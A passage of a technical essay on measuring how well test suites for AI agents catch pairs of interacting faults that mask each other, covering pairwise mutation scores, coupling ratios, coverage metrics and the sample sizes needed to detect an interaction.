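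The search orders combinations well for some programs and less well for others. In one program, every strict combination consisted of faults that the same tests kill, while in another only 5% did. The search also discards any combination that no test kills. A team looking for suite-level masking needs to keep those combinations and check each with a separate probe, as *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* does for single faults.

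For small programs, variational execution finds every such combination. It runs a program once while tracking the value each variable would have under every combination of faults. For each test, it produces a logical formula that describes which combinations make the test fail. In the small example from Wong and colleagues, one formula requires the second fault to be present and the first to be absent, which means the first fault masks the second. *Finding Higher Order Mutants Using Variational Execution* (2018) reports that the method found all 38 strongly subsuming combinations of 33 faults in 4.5 seconds, whereas a genetic search found 36 in 50 seconds.

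Wong and colleagues use a solver to find combinations of faults that at least one test detects. Searching instead for pairs that no test detects, where some test detects each fault alone, would list every masked pair. Nobody can do this in the same way for a language model, because the method has to follow every value through the program's code, and it already ran out of memory on some faults in the small Java programs.

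The prioritized search is easier to adapt to agents, since it only needs the results for single faults. Masking is most likely when few tests detect either fault and one faulty component receives the other's output. A team could rank the airline desk's 595 pairs on these two criteria and run the full suite on the top 50. That would take 1,950 runs, somewhat more than the single faults took. The ranking would be an educated guess, because no published data show which pairs of faults mask each other in agents.

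### Tests that are harder to silence

A team can also make masking less likely without running any pairs. The simplest measure, suggested by Wah's warning about trimmed suites, is to keep several tests for each fault even if one is enough for a perfect mutation score. The airline desk has 17 times as many pairs as single faults, so running every pair on the present suite takes as many test runs as running the single faults on a suite 17 times as large. The extra tests help only if they reach the fault in different ways.

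Comparing results item by item does not itself require new runs if the team has kept the individual verdicts. In the lenient-grader example, about 13 of 100 verdicts changed although the total stayed the same. That is a warning sign only if far fewer verdicts change when nothing is wrong. Wan and Wang reran about 1,100 passing combinations for each of the two Qwen models, and only 3 failed the second time for one model and 7 for the other. Failing combinations were less stable, and about one in ten passed when repeated. At those rates, a suite with 80 right and 20 wrong answers would show two or three chance differences, well below 13. But these models gave short answers without random sampling. Agents that take many steps vary more, so a team should first run the unchanged system twice to measure how often its verdicts change by chance.

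Checks on intermediate steps can catch faults that don't show in the final answer, and different checks complement each other. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's K-Outcome criterion, which also checks whether the agent completed the task, can detect 27 more of their mutants than K-Struct. In 17 of those 27, the agent still calls a broken tool. A pair of faults has to pass both checks to go undetected, which is harder than passing one.

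In the two-stage model of Gopinath and colleagues, a check for masked faults belongs between the stages, where it can compare the first stage's output with the correct value before a fault in the second stage hides the error. It therefore catches the first fault whether or not the second is present. In an agent, this could mean checking a tool's raw response before the agent reads it, or counting the bookings in the database after a retry.

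Strict checks on an agent's intermediate steps will raise false alarms, because a fault-free agent may reach the right answer by several routes. Intermediate checks also work only if there is a step between the two faults. If one fault deletes an instruction from a prompt and another reorders the documents in the same prompt, the model reads both changes at once, so there is no step between them to check. For such pairs, the team still has to run the two faults together.

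## How is coverage of interacting faults measured and reported?

A team can report how well its suite handles pairs of faults by counting either the combinations of changes its tests ran or the faulty pairs they caught. The two counts can differ widely because a suite can run every combination and still miss pairs whose faults mask each other.

### A mutation score for pairs

The most direct measure is a mutation score for second-order mutants:

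$$MS_2 = \frac{\text{pairs that at least one test kills}}{\text{killable pairs}}.$$

The score's denominator is hard to determine because nobody knows which of the surviving pairs a better test could kill. Suppose a suite kills 480 of 500 pairs. If the 20 survivors all behave exactly like the original system, the score is 100%, and if they are all real faults, it is 96%. *AgentAssay* presumes that a mutant is equivalent when enough trials show no difference, and notes that this can inflate the score. A team can narrow the range by writing separate probes for the survivors. If the probes show that five of the 20 are real faults, the score lies between 96% and 99%.

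A high score for pairs is also less impressive than it looks, because each pair gives the suite two chances to notice something. If the suite kills a share $s$ of single faults and no fault affects the detection of another, its expected score on random pairs is roughly

$$1-(1-s)^2.$$

T-Dev\*, the best of the smaller suites that Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested, killed 71.7% of the structural faults, so it should kill about 92% of random pairs. A score of 88% on pairs would be a sign of masking, even though it is higher than 71.7%.

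The expected score also depends on which faults the team pairs. T-Dev\* killed 92.5% of the tool faults but only 58.4% of the restriction faults. By the same formula, and assuming no masking, it would miss fewer than 1% of pairs of tool faults and about 17% of pairs of restriction faults. A team could therefore raise its score by including more tool faults.

A more useful figure considers only pairs in which the suite kills at least one fault alone, and gives the share of these pairs that no test kills:

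$$M = \frac{\text{pairs with } K_A \cup K_B \neq \emptyset \text{ and } K_{AB} = \emptyset}{\text{pairs with } K_A \cup K_B \neq \emptyset}.$$

This is the rate of suite-level masking, and $1-M$ is the probability $c$ that *AgentAssay* sets to 1 in its adequacy theorem. The single-fault results give the denominator, but measuring the numerator requires probes because some pairs may cancel so completely that the system works correctly.

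### The two coupling ratios

Gopinath and colleagues report the ratios κ, which counts only the tests that detected the separate faults, and C, which also counts newly failing tests. They define both ratios by comparing percentages of faults detected. By those definitions, κ and C were both exactly 1 in the Apache experiment, because the suites detected every individual fault and every pair. However, the published values of 0.99916 and 0.99931 are slopes fitted to numbers of failing tests. They still interpret the confidence interval for C, 0.998 to 1.000, as the share of complex faults caught.

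Anyone who copies these ratios has to specify which version they mean. If C compares percentages of faults, it exceeds 1 for any suite that misses some single faults, unless masking is common. For T-Dev\* it would be 0.92/0.717, or about 1.28, with no masking. If C compares numbers of tests, tests that start failing can offset tests that stop failing. In the Apache io library, an average of 0.54 tests per pair stopped failing and 0.17 started failing. Dividing the library's averages gives a κ of 0.93 and a C of 0.95.

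The average also depends on how much weight each library gets. If all 23 libraries count equally, the average κ is 0.967 instead of 0.999. Most of this difference comes from beanutils, and without it the average is 0.996. Equal weighting isn't necessarily better, because it gives the few pairs from beanutils as much weight as 100 pairs from another library. Reporting how many pairs lost no tests, some tests or all their tests would be more informative.

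### Probabilistic coupling

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, propose a measure for individual faults. They start from a test goal, such as running a particular line of code or killing a particular mutant. The probabilistic coupling between a goal $g$ and a real fault $f$ is

$$pc(g,f) = P(\text{a test detects } f \mid \text{the test satisfies } g).$$

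If two tests satisfy the goal and one detects the fault, the value is 0.5. Chen and colleagues take the highest value over all goals, because most goals concern code unrelated to the fault. On 231 real Java faults, this maximum closely approximated the probability that a suite satisfying all the goals detects the fault. It also takes much less computation than the alternative of assembling 100 suites for each fault and type of goal.

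They did not apply the measure to pairs of faults, but it is easy to adapt. We can treat the pair AB as the fault and killing A alone as the goal. The value is then the share of A's tests that still fail when B is present:

$$pc(A,AB) = \frac{|K_A \cap K_{AB}|}{|K_A|}.$$

Suppose tests 1 to 4 detect fault A, and tests 5 and 6 detect fault B. The table compares two possible results for the two faults combined.

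| Tests that kill the pair | Coupling from A | Coupling from B | Maximum | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a team keeps one random test for each fault, its trimmed suite catches the pair with probability 0.75 in both cases. The maximum matches this in the first case but is too low in the second, because it leaves out the contribution of the other fault's test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not capture how goals depend on each other. The maximum also does not show that, in the first case, neither of the tests for B still fails. Reporting both values is therefore better for pairs.

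A report should also give the number of tests that detect each fault alongside the ratio. About 30% of the 231 Java faults had only one test that detected them, and half had at least five. If only one test detects a fault, a second fault can hide it by making just that test pass.

Correlations between suites' first-order scores and their detection of a pair are a poor substitute for these figures. If nearly all suites catch the pair, detection varies too little for the correlation to be high. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bug that 91% of suites of a certain size detected. Assuming that mutation scores follow a bell curve, even a perfect relationship between score and detection would have produced a correlation of only 0.56. The maximum falls to about 0.27 when 99% of suites detect the fault. A weak correlation would therefore not show that first-order scores are useless for predicting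 the detection of pairs.

### Pairwise coverage

Pairwise coverage is the share of value combinations, across all pairs of factors, that appear in at least one test. Ten on/off changes form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so there are 180 combinations to cover.

Consider a suite with a baseline test, in which all ten changes are off, and one test for each change alone. For any two changes A and B, its 11 tests cover these combinations:

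| A | B | Covered by |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | the baseline |
| on | off | the test for A |
| off | on | the test for B |
| on | on | no test |

The suite covers three of the four combinations for every pair, or 135 of 180. Its pairwise coverage is therefore 75%, even though it never applies two changes together. This percentage is the same for any number of on/off changes. Three-way coverage, counted the same way, is 50%.

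The share of on/on combinations covered, 0 of 45, reveals the problem. Unlike overall pairwise coverage, it doesn't depend on how many strengths each change has. If each change can be off or have one of four strengths, each pair has 25 combinations. A suite that tests every strength of every change separately covers nine of them, so its pairwise coverage is 36%, but it still covers no combinations with both changes on.

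Even the on/on figure is easy to inflate. One additional test with all ten changes on covers all 45 on/on combinations and raises pairwise coverage to 100%. If this test fails, any of the ten changes could be responsible, and if it passes, some of them may have masked others. To show how well the suite covers masking, the team should also report how many pairs it tested with no other change present. That number is still 0 of 45, and testing every pair this way would take 45 more tests.

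Coverage also doesn't show whether a test would detect a fault. When Chen and colleagues reduced suites to the tests needed for full code coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to detect real faults, while most suites reduced using mutants kept it. Pairwise coverage has the same weakness as code coverage, because a pair of changes counts as covered even if the grader checks nothing they affect.

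### The interaction contrast and its interval

The interaction contrast gives the size of an interaction, but it combines four pass rates that each vary by chance. With $n$ independent runs in each condition, an approximate 95% interval is

$$IC \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}, \qquad V = \sum p(1-p),$$

where the sum covers the four pass rates $p$. At a pass rate of 0.80, each condition adds 0.16 to $V$, so $V = 0.64$. With 500 runs in each condition, the interval extends about 7 points either way. A measured contrast of zero is then compatible with a true interaction of 7 points in either direction.

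The number of runs needed to detect an effect of size $d$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{d^2}.$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. A main effect, meaning the effect of one change alone, compares only two pass rates, so $V$ is 0.32. In that case the formula matches the fixed-sample formula in *AgentAssay*. For a 10-point effect it gives

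$$\frac{7.85 \times 0.32}{0.01} \approx 250.$$

The estimate of an interaction between two perturbations has twice the variance of the estimate of a single perturbation's effect, so it needs about 500 runs per condition. Testing the interaction also takes twice as many conditions, so it takes four times as many runs in total.

| Effect to detect | Conditions | Runs in each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
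| 10-point main effect | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 10-point interaction | 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5-point interaction | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 3.3-point interaction (the lenient grader) | 4 | 4,600 | 18,000 |

The earlier figures of 317 and 630 runs are higher mainly because they are based on a 90% chance of detection. The last row uses the four reported scores from the lenient-grader example. A team could use 18,000 runs to confirm that interaction, but running each version 250 times with the strict grader would probably reveal the 10-point loss of accuracy.

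Testing many pairs produces more false alarms. If none of the airline desk's 595 pairs interacted, about 30 would still appear to do so at the 5% level. When it evaluates several scenarios, *AgentAssay* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. With 595 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/595. Detecting a 10-point interaction at that threshold takes about 1,460 runs per condition, compared with 500 at the 5% level.

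### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result from few runs is weak evidence that a pair of faults does no damage. Suppose the original system passes 40 of 50 runs, and so does a version with two faults. No test would find a significant difference, but the 95% interval for the difference extends about 16 percentage points either way, so the pair could be harmless or could lower the pass rate by 15 points.

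*AgentAssay* partly addresses this problem in its rule for comparing versions. A new version passes if the drop in pass rate is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of a chosen size. This is better than relying on non-significance alone, but a version can still pass too easily. Suppose the chosen size is 10 percentage points and each version gets 317 runs. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 75%, the one-sided p-value is about 0.065, so the new version passes. But the 90% interval for the drop extends to 10.4 points, so the data don't rule out a 10-point drop.

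An equivalence test assumes that two versions differ by too much until the data show otherwise. The team first chooses the largest difference it would tolerate, then declares the versions equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 5%. With a 10-point margin, the version in the example would fail the test. If both versions have a true pass rate of 0.80, the team needs about 275 runs per version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a 10-point margin, and about 1,100 with a 5-point margin.

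A weaker model paired with a lenient grader would pass an equivalence test on total scores, because together they leave the reported score unchanged. The test has to use a measurement that the lenient grader can't distort, such as accuracy on answers that people have graded independently.

### Coverage and scores in current AI work

*AgentAssay* measures coverage in five dimensions:

| Dimension | Formula |
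|---|---|
| Tools | tools used / tools available |
| Decision paths | different sequences of actions and tools observed / estimated number of possible sequences |
| States | $1-e^{-s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the number of different states observed and $\lambda$ is the number expected |
| Boundaries | extreme parameter values tested / extreme values identified |
| Models | models tested / models the agent should support |

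These measures don't count pairs of faults, or even pairs of ordinary settings. Suppose an agent has five tools and should support two models. The tests use all five tools with the first model but only one with the second. Tool coverage and model coverage are both 100%, although only six of the ten tool-model combinations have been tested.

Path coverage comes closest to measuring combinations, because a path records which tools the agent used together and in what order. But its denominator is an estimate based on how many paths appeared only once or twice, so coverage can fall when the tests find a new path. If the tests find 20 different paths, six of them once and three of them twice, the estimated total is 26 and coverage is 77%. Finding one more new path raises the estimate to about 29 and lowers coverage to 72%.

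State coverage depends on the team's choice of $\lambda$. Fifty observed states give 63% coverage if $\lambda$ is 50 and 86% if $\lambda$ is 25.

The framework takes the geometric mean of the five values, and a team can require a minimum mean before release. An agent can therefore meet the requirement without being tested on two faults together. The paper proposes that suites with higher coverage detect more faults and refers to its experiments for confirmation, but the results include no coverage values.

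One part of the framework calculates coverage from recorded runs, with no new calls to the agent. A team that keeps such records could also count the pairs of tools, or of tool failures, that occurred in the same run, again without new calls.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh report their results in more detail, giving mutation scores by family of fault, by operator and by kill criterion, with the number of killable mutants for each criterion. They also report their sampling limits, which were at most 50 mutants per operator in each workflow, and at most 10 in the largest one. Their tool records the random seed, the model, the version of the code and a checksum of each workflow file, so another team can check that it is testing the same thing.

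The score tables omit the size of each suite. For the airline desk, the full suite has 13 tests, the one that imitates a task benchmark has five, and the random one has about one. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the differences in score entirely to which tests each suite selects, but a larger suite usually catches more faults regardless of the selection method. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each suite with a random suite of the same size. This comparison would matter at least as much for pairs, because a larger suite often has more tests that can still detect a fault when another one is masked.

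Robustness benchmarks, such as AgentPerturb by Xu and colleagues, usually report one result for each kind of change. To calculate the loss from two changes made together, a reader of these results has to assume how the effects combine.

All three works state that they test one change at a time, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh call their mutants first-order. But a reader who sees only a headline score such as 0.717 wouldn't know that it covers only single faults.

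### What a claim about pairs should include

Suppose a team reports that its suite for the airline desk catches 98% of paired faults, based on 49 of 50 pairs. A reader needs the following information to judge the claim:

- The order of the faults, and whether a change that takes two edits counts as one fault or two.
- How the team chose the pairs. If it drew the 50 pairs at random from all 595, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 89.5% to 99.6%, so around 60 pairs could still escape. If it picked pairs that seemed likely to mask each other, the result doesn't give a rate for the rest.
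- The denominator. The 50 could be all the pairs the team ran, or only those it considered killable. In the second case, the reader also needs the number of excluded pairs and the evidence that they were harmless.
- The kill rule, including whether it compares total scores or individual answers, and whether it looks only for drops.
- The number of repeats, and how often the unchanged system meets the kill rule by chance.
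- The surviving pairs by name. "One pair survived" gives a developer nothing to fix. If the report instead names the missing handoff and the seat-change permission, the developer can restore the handoff, check the permission and add a test for each.
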